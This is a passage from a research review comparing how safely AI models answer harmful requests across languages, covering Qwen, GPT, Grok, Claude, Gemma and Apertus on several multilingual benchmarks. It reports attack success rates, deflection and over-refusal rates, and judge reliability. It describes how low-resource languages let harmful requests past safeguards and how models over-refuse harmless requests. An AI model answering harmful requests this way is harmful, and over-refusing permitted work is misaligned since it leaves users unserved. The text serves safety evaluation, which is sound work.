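| Gap as an odds ratio | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

Combining text and image harm gives a similar reversal. Qwen2-VL was 2.5 points safer in the other eight languages than in English and Chinese, while Qwen3-VL was 7.8 points less safe in those eight.

The early advantage of the other languages probably came from weaker understanding rather than real protection. Shi and colleagues think models understood the images better when the question was in English or Chinese, and so were more likely to grasp what the question was really about and answer it. In one of their examples, a model answered an English question harmfully, but when the question was in Arabic, it misread the same image and gave an off-topic answer that counted as safe. The researchers expect such hidden risks to surface as models get better at reading images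 in more languages.

The step from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL fits that prediction. Although the upgrade improved safety on average, the ASR on this half of the test rose by 1.6 points in the other eight languages, the only increase in either table, while it fell by 5.8 points in English and Chinese. Part of the rise could come from model size, though, because the smallest model tested went from 2B to 3B and a larger model may understand more.

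Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes support for 39 languages besides English and Chinese, up from 10 in Qwen2.5-VL, and accuracy above 70% in reading text in images for 32 of them. Better reading could have exposed more harm in those languages and offset some of the gain from better safety training. But about two thirds of the shift in the gap, 7.3 of 11.2 points, had already happened by Qwen2.5-VL, so the wider language support in Qwen3-VL can explain at most the remaining third.

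Nearly all of Qwen3-VL's progress on image harm was in images containing text, which is also where differences in reading ability between languages should matter most. Over the three Qwen generations, the ASR for images that showed only words went from 43.6% to 42.4% and then to 31.5%, while the ASR for pictures without words hardly changed (21.3%, 22.7% and 20.4%). These figures use corrected labels, because the rows for the three generations seem to be mislabeled in one version of the paper. Their averages match the paper's other results only when the labels are swapped.

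These results make the ASR for image harm a poor measure of how well safety training works in a language. In an early version of the paper, Shi and colleagues accept this and describe the ASR as a measure of exposure to risk. A Finnish speaker who gets a useless answer to a harmful question has not received harmful help, even if the model simply misunderstood. But protection that depends on misunderstanding is likely to weaken as the model gets better at Finnish. This problem affects the text results less, since misunderstanding would lower the ASR in the less familiar languages and make the gap look smaller than it is.

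The 256-token limit on answers probably works the same way. Models often need more tokens to write the same sentence in Arabic or Finnish than in English, so the limit cuts off more of the answer in those languages. Any harmful content after the cut would go uncounted.

### Larger models within each generation

Size made a large difference within a generation. In Qwen2.5-VL, the ASR fell from 54.78% in the 3B model to 38.21% in the 7B model. This 16.6-point drop is more than twice the 7.3-point difference between the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL averages.

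Shi and colleagues then compared how much the two groups of languages gained from a larger model. They used the relative reduction, meaning the fall in ASR as a share of the smaller model's ASR. In Qwen3-VL, going from 2B to 8B cut the ASR by just over 60% in English and Chinese and by about 46% in the other languages, a difference of 13.45 points. They also repeated the analysis with Qwen-Guard, Alibaba's own judge model, in place of GPT-5:

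| Sizes compared | Extra reduction in English and Chinese, GPT-5 as judge | Extra reduction, Qwen-Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2B to 7B | 3.65 points | 1.07 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B to 7B | 6.07 points | 6.60 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 13.45 points | 5.49 points |

English and Chinese gained more than the other languages in all three generations, whichever judge was used. With GPT-5 as the judge, their advantage grew with each generation. With Qwen-Guard, it was close to zero in Qwen2-VL and slightly smaller in Qwen3-VL than in Qwen2.5-VL. The finding that English and Chinese gained more is therefore fairly well supported, but whether their advantage grew over time depends on the judge. The largest Qwen3-VL model tested has four times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 2.3 times for Qwen2.5-VL, so a bigger effect in Qwen3-VL would not be surprising even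 without a trend across generations.

Each of these numbers is the difference between two percentage reductions, not a language gap. A positive number means that the ratio between the two groups moved in favour of English and Chinese. With reductions of 60% in English and Chinese and 46% in the other languages, the ratio of the ASR in the other languages to the ASR in English and Chinese rises by about a third. The gap in percentage points can still shrink. If the small model had an ASR of 40% in English and Chinese and 60% elsewhere, those reductions would bring the rates to 16% and about 32%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 16.

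Each generation's average covers a different set of model sizes, which affects the comparison between generations. Half of the Qwen2-VL average comes from a 2B model, but only a third of the Qwen3-VL average does. If larger models are safer, especially in English and Chinese, this would make Qwen3-VL look somewhat safer and its gap somewhat wider. But it probably doesn't explain the main result. Going from 2B to 8B raised the ratio by about a third, while the ratio for text harm rose by more than 40% between Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, whose mixes of sizes are fairly similar. Qwen2.5-VL is harder to compare because its set has no 2B model.

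### The judges and the source data

GPT-5 helped write the requests and then judged the answers, which could bias the results. In an early version of the paper, Shi and colleagues replied that GPT-5 wrote only the requests, and that GPT-5.1 and Qwen-Guard judged the answers. They counted a verdict only if both judges agreed, and marked disagreements as uncertain. In later versions, GPT-5 is the main judge and Qwen-Guard serves as a check in certain analyses, so the early reply doesn't fully cover the later results.

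Even so, a judge that is too strict or too lenient would create a language gap only if its errors differed between languages. GPT-5 disagreed with people on 8.6% of the answers in English and Chinese and on 6.8% in the other languages. Errors at those rates could produce a gap of 11.9 points only if most of them made English and Chinese look safer than they were and the other languages less safe. GPT-5 would also have to make such errors much more often for Qwen3-VL than for Qwen2-VL. This is unlikely, though the human check used answers from MiniCPM, so GPT-5's accuracy on Qwen's answers could differ.

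It is harder to say which judge to believe where they disagree about size. Qwen-Guard agreed with people between 90.6% and 95.3% of the time in Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish and French, almost the same as GPT-5. Neither judge is fully independent, because Qwen-Guard comes from the company that made the models it was judging and GPT-5 helped write the questions.

Qwen-Guard would be less useful if the benchmark added languages with less text available. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen-Guard's labels with human labels on 50 harmful requests per language. They matched in 100% of cases in Korean, 86% in Bengali and 70% in Swahili. The human raters worked from Korean translations of the answers, so translation errors may explain some mismatches.

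Another possible weakness is that developers may have trained the models on some of the test requests, since many come from older public datasets. About a quarter of the text-harm requests come from XSafety and 8.5% from VLGuard, while the rest are new. For image harm, 43% come from MM-SafetyBench and 16% from VLGuard. If developers trained on these requests mainly in English, a newer model could look safer in English without having become safer on unfamiliar requests.

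Shi and colleagues answered questions about this overlap by splitting the results by source for three of the models, none of them Qwen. In MiniCPM, the gap for text harm was present in all three sources:

| Source of the text-harm requests | MiniCPM, English and Chinese | MiniCPM, other languages | Llama-3.2-V, English and Chinese | Llama-3.2-V, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 12.67% | 25.78% | 12.21% | 18.03% |
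| XSafety | 45.65% | 55.33% | 23.38% | 21.33% |
| New requests | 73.64% | 81.72% | 21.01% | 24.35% |

Llama's gap reversed on the XSafety requests but appeared in the other two sources. Both models had a gap on the new requests, which is reassuring because no developer could have trained on those requests before the benchmark existed. However, MiniCPM's gap was larger in points on VLGuard (13.1) than on the new requests (8.1), as we would expect if familiarity with older datasets played some part. The same breakdown for the three Qwen generations would show whether the gap widened on new requests as well.

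### Which languages count as high-resource

Lingua-SafetyBench compares English and Chinese with a group of languages that includes some with plenty of text online, such as German and Russian. Arabic is the only language in that group that also appears in MultiJail, and Lee and colleagues count it as medium-resource. None of the benchmark's ten languages is low-resource in the way Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are. It therefore measures the gap between Qwen's two main languages and other well-supported ones, and can't be used to determine what happened to Bengali speakers.

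Attack success rate (ASR) is not always higher in low-resource languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the 32B version of Qwen3 had an ASR 12 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and attributed this to the model's poor comprehension of Yoruba. Adding Yoruba to Lingua-SafetyBench might well shrink the measured gap without the models being any better protected.

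Moving a single language between groups can also change the result. An early version of the paper counted only English as high-resource for models from outside China. Llama-3.2-V's ASR for text harm was then 6.61% in English and 24.38% in the other nine languages, a gap of 17.8 points. The later version adds Chinese to the high-resource group, which gives 20.87% against 23.04%, a gap of 2.2 points. These figures imply an ASR of about 35% in Chinese. Llama was much safer in English than in the remaining eight languages, but less safe in Chinese, so averaging English and Chinese hides most of the gap between English and the other languages.

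The grouping makes more sense for Qwen, but the groups are still not uniform. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Russian was safer than English. Averaged over all eleven models, Finnish had the highest ASR of the ten languages at 44.0%, while Norwegian, also a fairly small language, was one of the two safest along with English at 37.5%. Shi and colleagues suspect that models were simply worse at following instructions in Norwegian. Script made almost no difference for Qwen3-VL, which had an ASR of 31.3% in Latin-alphabet languages and 31.2% in the others.

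Other model families don't always protect users better in English and Chinese. Gemma-3 was safer outside those two languages, with an ASR for text harm of 40.7% in English and 29.6% on average in the other nine languages. InternVL3.5, from China, had a gap of only 1.3 points for text harm. We can't tell from single models whether upgrades widen the gap in their families, but these results make it unsafe to assume that every family followed the same pattern as Qwen.

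### Does the gap depend on the images?

People mostly type their requests without an image, so it matters whether the text-harm results hold without one. Shi and colleagues tested this on InternVL3.5, Llama-3.2-V and MiniCPM by removing the images. The average ASR fell from 43.8% to 19.1% in English and Chinese, and from 47.9% to 28.2% in the other languages. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 4.1 to 9.0 points, and the ratio from 1.09 to 1.47.

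The average again doesn't show how much the models differ. Without images, the gap was 17.4 points in MiniCPM, 9.1 in Llama and 0.6 in InternVL. Because the rates are much lower, an ASR from Lingua-SafetyBench also doesn't indicate how often a model would answer the same harmful question asked on its own.

An independent text-only test found a gap in a much larger Qwen model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave models the same number of requests in English and in each of three other languages, and scored their safety from 0 to 1. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, scored 0.67 in English and 0.60 over all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.58 in the other three. Only two of the fourteen models had a larger drop from their English score to their four-language score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both measures, so a model can pass the test in all four languages.

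Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found Qwen3 to be 1.5 points safer in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones on MultiJail. The two findings are compatible, because Lee and colleagues' high-resource group includes Italian and Vietnamese, which Shi and colleagues would place with the less protected languages, and a model may deflect more often in Lee and colleagues' low-resource languages. Neither text-only test covers earlier Qwen generations, so they can be used to check the gap in Qwen3 but not whether it widened.

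### Larger and newer models

The seven Qwen models in the main comparison are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. For reference, Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemini-3, and the results don't point to a simple effect of size. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had almost no overall gap between the English-Chinese pair and the other languages. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3 had large gaps for text harm, with more harmful answers outside English and Chinese.

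Qwen2.5-VL-72B does not follow the pattern of the smaller models in its generation, where English and Chinese gained more than the other languages from the step from 3B to 7B. Perhaps a model has to be much larger before the other languages catch up. But the overall gap combines results for harm in text and harm in images, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Qwen2-VL had an overall gap of 2.5 points in favour of the other languages, although it was less safe in them when the harm was in the text. A near-zero overall gap is therefore weaker evidence of even protection than a near-zero gap for each type of harm would be.

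Qwen3-VL-32B is more direct evidence against the idea that size alone will close the gap. It is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-72B and four times as large as the biggest Qwen3-VL model in the main comparison, yet it still protected English and Chinese speakers from harm in text much better than speakers of other languages.

These three models were also tested on far fewer pairs. Shi and colleagues don't state how many they used, but all the percentages they report fit 300 per language, or 3,000 in total, about 3% of the benchmark. With an ASR around 30%, the margin of error on an overall gap would be roughly four points. If half of the pairs were text-harm requests, the margin for those would be about six points. Samples of this size could reveal a large gap but couldn't show that Qwen2.5-VL-72B has none.

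Alibaba has since released a fourth generation. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the company published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026, so researchers could run it on their own machines and give it the same test. The flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has kept its weights closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Outsiders can test it only as a service, so they can't hold the model and its settings fixed as Shi and colleagues did.

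## Do newer releases protect speakers of African languages as well as English speakers?

Newer models usually give fewer harmful answers in African languages than their predecessors did, but most still refuse harmful requests less often in those languages than in English. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.1% to 9.3% in African languages and from 39.9% to 5.8% in English. Whether the gap with English is narrowing depends on the measure and the model family. The main evidence comes from TukaBench, a test that Akinode and colleagues ran on several generations of the same model families.

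### What TukaBench measures

TukaBench covers English and seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. Akinode and colleagues rank Hausa and Amharic just below Swahili in the amount of text available and put Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba at the bottom, without giving numerical cutoffs. They left out languages with even less text because they needed reliable translators and raters, and they warn that their results may understate the problem for those languages.

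The harmful requests come in three sets, each with an English version. The translated set has 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English test, and keeps their Western setting. The adapted set moves the same 100 requests to African settings. For example, a question about cheating in online exams becomes one about national exams in Uganda. The third set has 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English. Translators then changed the places and institutions to suit each language. Local content matters because MultiJail's translated requests have none, as *AfriGuard* (2026), another paper on safety in African languages, points out.

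The instructions for the judge model, GPT-4.1, define a deflection as an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive answer, so the label doesn't always mean that the tested model misunderstood the request. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro understands English but still deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in that language.

Unless stated otherwise, the rates below weight the three sets equally, and the African average excludes isiXhosa because some Grok results are missing. All the rates are for plain requests without an added attack. Averaged over 16 models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in African languages, a gap of 1.4 points. Refusal rates differed more, at 78.1% in English and 62.7% in African languages. Most of that difference came from deflections, which made up 6.1% of responses in English and 20.1% in African languages.

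### Three generations of GPT

The GPT results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR in English | 39.9% | 16.5% | 5.8% |
| ASR in African languages | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| Gap in points | −1.8 | +7.0 | +3.5 |
| Gap as a ratio | 0.95 | 1.42 | 1.60 |
| Gap as an odds ratio | 0.93 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| Refusals in English | 56.3% | 79.0% | 90.7% |
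| Refusals in African languages | 17.8% | 60.7% | 83.1% |
| Difference in refusal rates, in points | 38.5 | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| Deflections in African languages | 44.1% | 15.8% | 7.6% |

Judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone, GPT-3.5 protected speakers of African languages and English speakers about equally badly. But it refused only 17.8% of the harmful requests in African languages and deflected 44.1%, so it often avoided giving a harmful answer only by giving a useless one. GPT-4o deflected much less, and a 7.0-point gap in ASR appeared between African languages and English. GPT-5.2 halved that gap, but the ratio of the African-language ASR to the English ASR kept rising.

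The difference in refusal rates is the most favourable measure, and it shrank from 38.5 to 7.6 points. However, it had to shrink as refusals approached 100% in every language. Speakers of African languages received answers that were not refusals 1.9 times as often as English speakers with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and 1.8 times as often with GPT-5.2.

Leaving out the deflections gives a similar result. Among the remaining answers, the harmful share fell from 41% to 17% and then 6% in English, and from 68% to 28% and then 10% in African languages. The African-language share stayed at 1.6 or 1.7 times the English share. This suggests that each upgrade reduced harmful answers by about the same proportion in both, and that GPT-3.5's deflections had hidden an existing gap. The calculation assumes that the deflected requests would otherwise have led to harmful answers and refusals in the same proportions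 as the rest, which may not be true.

Chance could also explain some of the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The margin of error on GPT-5.2's English ASR is roughly two points, and a rate of 6.5% instead of 5.8% would cancel the rise in the ratio. The halving of the gap in points is uncertain for the same reason. The difference in refusal rates fell by almost 11 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

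When assembling the 343 new requests, Akinode and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to filter out those it easily refused. This makes GPT-5.2 look less safe relative to other models, and the effect may be strongest in English, the language in which people first wrote the requests. Without those 343 requests, the gap still falls from about 9 points with GPT-4o to 3.5 with GPT-5.2, and the ratio still rises from 1.7 to 1.9, so the filter doesn't explain why the two measures move in opposite directions.

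### Grok and Gemma

xAI's Grok models followed a different path:

| | Grok-3 | Grok-4 | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR in English | 32.8% | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| ASR in African languages | 31.5% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Gap in points | −1.3 | −14.1 | −6.3 |
| Gap as a ratio | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Gap as an odds ratio | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Refusals in English | 59.4% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Refusals in African languages | 45.8% | 78.7% | 78.1% |
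| Difference in refusal rates, in points | 13.6 | −6.6 | 0.6 |

xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the study, so the Grok-4 results are incomplete and the sharp swing in the middle column may not be real. The comparison between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3 is more reliable, though Grok-3 also lacks results for isiXhosa. Between those two releases, the ASR fell by 19.9 points in African languages and 14.9 points in English.

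Grok-4.3 refused harmful requests almost equally often in English and in African languages, so the refusal rate in African languages has caught up. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 6.3 percentage points lower in African languages because it deflected more often, 10.3% of the time compared with 3.4% in English. The lower ASR is therefore not a sign that speakers of African languages are better protected than English speakers.

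Google's Gemma is the clearest case of an upgrade that helped only English speakers. From Gemma-3-27B to Gemma-4-31B, the English ASR fell from 26.1% to 15.4%, while the ASR in African languages rose from 15.6% to 16.6%. That one-point rise is too small to mean much, but it shows no sign of the improvement seen in English. The African-language ASR went from 10.5 points below the English ASR to 1.2 points above it, and the ratio between them rose from 0.60 to 1.08. Refusals rose from 64.8% to 81.9% in English but fell from 75.5% to 68.8% in African languages. In the Qwen models that Shi and colleagues tested, English and Chinese improved most on text harm, but the other languages improved too.

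Gemma's average also does not show large changes in individual languages, including two spoken in Nigeria. Rates in the study's appendix imply that, with the upgrade, the ASR on the 343 African-written requests fell from 35.5% to 16.9% in Hausa but rose from 13.7% to 26.6% in Yoruba.

### Which languages gained most from GPT-5.2?

GPT-5.2 had a lower ASR than GPT-4o in every language and on all three sets of requests. But the gains were uneven:

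| Language | GPT-4o, translated set | GPT-5.2, translated set | GPT-4o, all three sets | GPT-5.2, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 1% | 16.5% | 5.8% |
| Swahili | 9% | 0% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Hausa | 8% | 4% | 18.2% | 7.2% |
| Amharic | 22% | 2% | 24.9% | 7.3% |
| isiXhosa | 11% | 1% | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| Igbo | 21% | 3% | 25.6% | 11.2% |
| Chichewa | 14% | 2% | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| Yoruba | 20% | 8% | 30.6% | 11.4% |

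On the translated requests, the ASR was almost the same in Amharic and Yoruba at first, but it fell to 2% in Amharic and only to 8% in Yoruba. GPT-5.2 refused 79% of these requests in Yoruba and at least 93% in every other language. With 100 requests per language, the difference between 2% and 8% could be due to chance, but the difference in refusals is probably real.

Over all three sets, GPT-5.2's rates for Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and isiXhosa are all close to 7%, within about 1.5 points of English. Its rates for Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba, the three languages with the least text, are all close to 11%, and the Yoruba rate is more than five points above the English one. The small gap in Swahili helps to explain why Lee and colleagues found no gap for GPT-5.2 on MultiJail, whose only African language is Swahili.

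### When a model begins to understand Amharic

Amharic is the only one of these languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. Language models break its script, Ge'ez, into many more fragments than Latin text, and Akinode and colleagues suspect this makes Amharic harder for them to understand. Models deflected far more often in Amharic than in Hausa, although similar amounts of text are available in both languages.

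Grok-4.3 deflected the African-written requests in Amharic less often than Grok-3 did, 27.4% of the time compared with 50.1%. Refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, but the attack success rate (ASR) also rose, from 13.1% to 18.4%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that Grok-4.3 understood more of the requests, and that some that used to get irrelevant answers now got harmful ones.

In Amharic, Grok-4.3 seemed about as likely as Grok-3 to help with harmful requests that it understood. Excluding deflections, 26% of Grok-3's answers and 25% of Grok-4.3's were harmful. Safety training in Amharic apparently didn't improve enough to offset the newer model's better comprehension. In English, where Grok-3 already understood most requests, the same share fell from 44% to 24%.

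This is one result for one language, and the rise of 5.3 points is about as large as chance could produce with 343 requests. Akinode and colleagues' totals also don't show whether the requests that Grok-3 deflected were the ones that Grok-4.3 answered harmfully. On the other two sets, Grok's ASR in Amharic fell from 19% to 7% and from 30% to 7%. Better comprehension therefore doesn't always raise the ASR. The effect depends on whether the model also recognizes the request as harmful.

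### Three Claude models that look the same in English

On the translated set, three of Anthropic's Claude models had almost the same ASR in English but very different rates in African languages:

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Swahili | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Amharic | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Hausa | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| isiXhosa | 33% | 9% | 10% |
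| Igbo | 34% | 14% | 7% |
| Chichewa | 47% | 8% | 3% |
| Yoruba | 58% | 8% | 7% |

The gap between Yoruba and English was 56 points for Haiku 4.5, 7 for Sonnet 5 and 5 for Opus 4.8. An English test would not have distinguished the three models. Even a multilingual test might have missed the problem with Haiku 4.5, since Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of no more than 4.4% for it on MultiJail's ten languages.

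Haiku 4.5 is both the oldest of the three models and in the lowest tier, so its high rates could come from either difference, or both. Anthropic released it in October 2025 as part of its small, fast class, followed by Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Sonnet 5 in June. Comparing the other two models helps a little. Sonnet 5 is slightly newer than Opus 4.8 but refused less often in African languages (63.4% against 79.9%), so being newer evidently wasn't enough to make up for their other differences.

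A lower ASR didn't always come from more refusals. In isiXhosa, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 both refused 47% of the translated requests, but Sonnet 5 had a much lower ASR because it deflected another 44%, compared with 20% for Haiku 4.5. If a successor to Sonnet 5 understands isiXhosa better, it could give harmful answers to some of the requests Sonnet 5 deflected, as may have happened with Grok in Amharic.

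Haiku's weakness in Yoruba fits its limited command of the language. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, Haiku 4.5's score on a test of general knowledge was 52.7% of its English score when tested in Yoruba and 78.3% when tested in Swahili. Haiku may have understood enough Yoruba to give harmful help but not enough to recognize reliably when it should refuse.

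Haiku's successor does much better on this kind of test. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* puts Haiku 5.5 at 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5%. This version and the earlier one used different translations of the questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the new translations alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The test still measures comprehension, not safety, and TukaBench doesn't yet cover these newer models.

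Anthropic's own safety tests of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 included none of TukaBench's seven African languages. Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and 96.7% of Sonnet 5's answers were harmless, against 97.5% of Opus 4.8's (both without the extra instructions that the company adds in its own app). Readers could not predict from that difference of less than one point that the two models' refusal rates in African languages would differ by more than 16 points.

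### Does local content make the gap wider?

Akinode and colleagues conclude that requests with African content expose more failures than direct translations do, and that tests based only on translation therefore underestimate the risk. Their results support this, but the increase is larger in English than in African languages. These are averages over the nine models for which they give results by language:

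| Set of requests | ASR in English | ASR in African languages | Gap in points | Difference in refusal rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.8% | 15.3% | +9.5 | 17.5 |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% | +3.5 | 16.1 |
| Written for African settings | 22.5% | 20.0% | −2.5 | 12.8 |

The English ASR almost quadruples from the first set to the last, while the African average rises by about a third, so the gap disappears and then reverses. Speakers of African languages appear much less safe than English speakers when only the translated requests are used, but slightly safer when only the African-written requests are used. The difference in refusal rates changes less and always favours English.

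Familiarity may explain this, as with the older datasets in Lingua-SafetyBench. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and new wording and settings would remove any advantage that English had on its original requests. The filter could also contribute, because the third set contains only requests that one strong model did not easily refuse, and people first wrote them in English.

The reversal is clearest in Opus 4.8. This table compares its ASR with its scores on Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, which Anthropic reports in the same document as its safety tests:

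| Language | Knowledge score | ASR, translated set | ASR, African-written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 82.9% | 7% | 8.2% |
| Yoruba | 84.4% | 7% | 10.5% |
| Chichewa | 85.6% | 3% | 11.4% |
| Hausa | 86.8% | 3% | 13.4% |
| Swahili | 89.2% | 1% | 11.9% |
| Amharic | 89.3% | 0% | 16.3% |
| English | 92.9% | 2% | 19.8% |

On the translated requests, Opus 4.8 tended to be safer in the languages it was more proficient in, though this pattern depends on a handful of answers. It tended to be less safe in those same languages when the requests were African-written. The difference between Igbo and English in the last column is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

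Opus 4.8 refused 79.3% of the African-written requests in Igbo and 70.0% in English. Deflection doesn't explain that difference, because the model deflected about as often in Igbo (12.5%) as in English (10.2%). Some requests may sound more clearly harmful after translation, or the model may refuse more requests on sensitive topics in languages it handles less well. The local details in the requests also vary between languages.

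### Are newer models just refusing more of everything?

TukaBench also includes 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about getting an edge in online exams. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of these requests refused rose from 45% to 72% in English and from an average of 41% to 59% in the six African languages. From Grok-3 to Grok-4.3, it rose from 32% to 52% in English and from 31% to 44% in the African languages.

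General caution may therefore explain part of the fall in ASR, especially in English, where over-refusal rose most. The upgrade also made Grok about equally useful in English and in African languages. Grok-3 answered 51% of the harmless requests in English and 37% in African languages, while Grok-4.3 answered 41% in both.

The over-refusal rates look too high. TukaBench gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 46% in English, while Anthropic found a rate of 0.36% for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in its seven test languages. TukaBench's requests were closer to harmful ones, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The published instructions for the judge, GPT-4.1, describe the user's request as harmful. If the researchers also used those instructions for the harmless requests, GPT-4.1 may have misread some cautious answers as refusals. The change in over-refusal between generations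 is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

### The judge and the human raters

Native speakers often disagreed with the judge. Akinode and colleagues took answers from five models to the same 50 harmful requests in six African languages, 1,500 answers in all, and had three native speakers label each one. GPT-4.1 matched the majority of the raters 65% of the time:

| Language | Agreement between GPT-4.1 and human raters |
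|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% |
| Hausa | 70% |
| Chichewa | 66% |
| Yoruba | 61% |
| Igbo | 58% |
| Amharic | 57% |

Two newer judges did only slightly better, at 70% for Gemini 3.5 and 68% for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 93% that Shi and colleagues reported for their judge, because choosing among three labels is harder than choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". People also found some answers hard to classify. The three raters each chose a different label for 85 answers, 36 of them in Amharic, and the researchers left those out when calculating agreement. Still, the judges' weak results support the conclusion of *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* that AI judges can't yet replace native speakers.

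The errors matter because the raters found much more harm than the judge did. By their labels, the ASR in African languages was 47.0% for GPT-4o and 25.7% for GPT-5.2. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, but the judge's average ASR for African languages did not exceed 28.8% for GPT-4o or 12.9% for GPT-5.2 on any of the three sets.

Human raters still saw a clear improvement from one generation to the next, but a smaller one than the judge's labels showed. The ASR in African languages fell by 45% according to the raters and by 60% according to the judge's labels, which showed a 65% fall in English. If the judge's English labels are about right, speakers of African languages fell further behind English speakers, in relative terms, than the judge's results suggest.

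Progress is most doubtful in Amharic. The raters found that GPT-5.2 refused only 18% of the harmful requests, while by the judge's labels it refused at least 57% on every set. Even if the ten answers on which the raters split three ways were all refusals, the raters' figure would be only 38%. By their labels, the ASR fell only from 32% to 28%, so the drop from 22% to 2% on the translated set may partly reflect the judge's errors. Progress in Swahili is better supported, since by the raters' labels the ASR fell from 46% to 16% and refusals rose from 48% to 80%.

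The raters didn't label any English answers, so their results don't show the language gap. If GPT-4.1 judges English answers fairly accurately but misses harm in African languages, GPT-5.2's real gap is larger than the measured 3.5 points. Human labels for the English answers to the same 50 requests would show how much larger.

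## Does making a model larger narrow the gap?

Making a model larger doesn't reliably narrow the language gap. Researchers have compared two sizes from the same release in a few model families. The gap was smaller in the larger Llama 3.1 model and wider in the larger Apertus model, while the result for Qwen 2.5 depended on the test. Upgrading Apertus without changing its size lowered its attack success rate (ASR) far more than adding 62 billion parameters did, although the upgrade helped little in several African languages.

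### Two test sets in up to 60 languages

The Apertus results come from MSafeTemp, a dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues published in October 2026. It has two test sets. One starts from 200 English requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety test, and covers 60 languages. These requests are single, direct sentences. The other starts from 500 requests in the WildGuardMix collection and covers 44 languages. Many of these requests are longer and include wording meant to get past a model's safeguards.

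The researchers had a language model produce many variants of each request in every language. Most are translations, but some are localized, meaning they mention groups, institutions or events from the place where people speak the language. Each model received about 213,000 HarmBench prompts and 362,000 WildGuard prompts, including harmless requests. The results are less precise than they would be with that many independent prompts, because the variants of a request resemble each other. The margin of error is about two points for an average over the translated requests and about four for a typical English rate on HarmBench.

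The judge model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B. The researchers left out answers that had broken down, for example into endless repetition, when scoring WildGuard, but they scored every answer on HarmBench. Safety specialists who were native or fluent speakers rated a sample of the prompts in 11 languages, none of them African, and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness.

### Apertus with 8 and 70 billion parameters

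Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Neuwinger and colleagues are also at ETH Zurich. The developers publish the training data and code as well as the models, so outsiders can check what else differs between the two sizes.

| | HarmBench, 8B | HarmBench, 70B | WildGuard, 8B | WildGuard, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on the original English requests | 8.5% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
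| ASR on translated requests | 10.1% | 13.0% | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| Gap in points | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap as a ratio | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Gap as an odds ratio | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| ASR on localized requests | 12.2% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Over-refusal | 10.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 7.5% |

For translated requests, the gap was wider in the larger model on every measure and both test sets, mostly because the larger model was less safe than the smaller one in languages other than English. The English rate on WildGuard fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, but that is a difference of about five requests and could be chance.

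The original English requests are worded differently from the translated variants, which could distort the gap. The researchers also made English variants the same way as the translated ones. With those as the English baseline, the gap grew from 3.3 to 7.7 points on HarmBench and from 4.2 to 9.9 points on WildGuard, so the wording doesn't explain the result.

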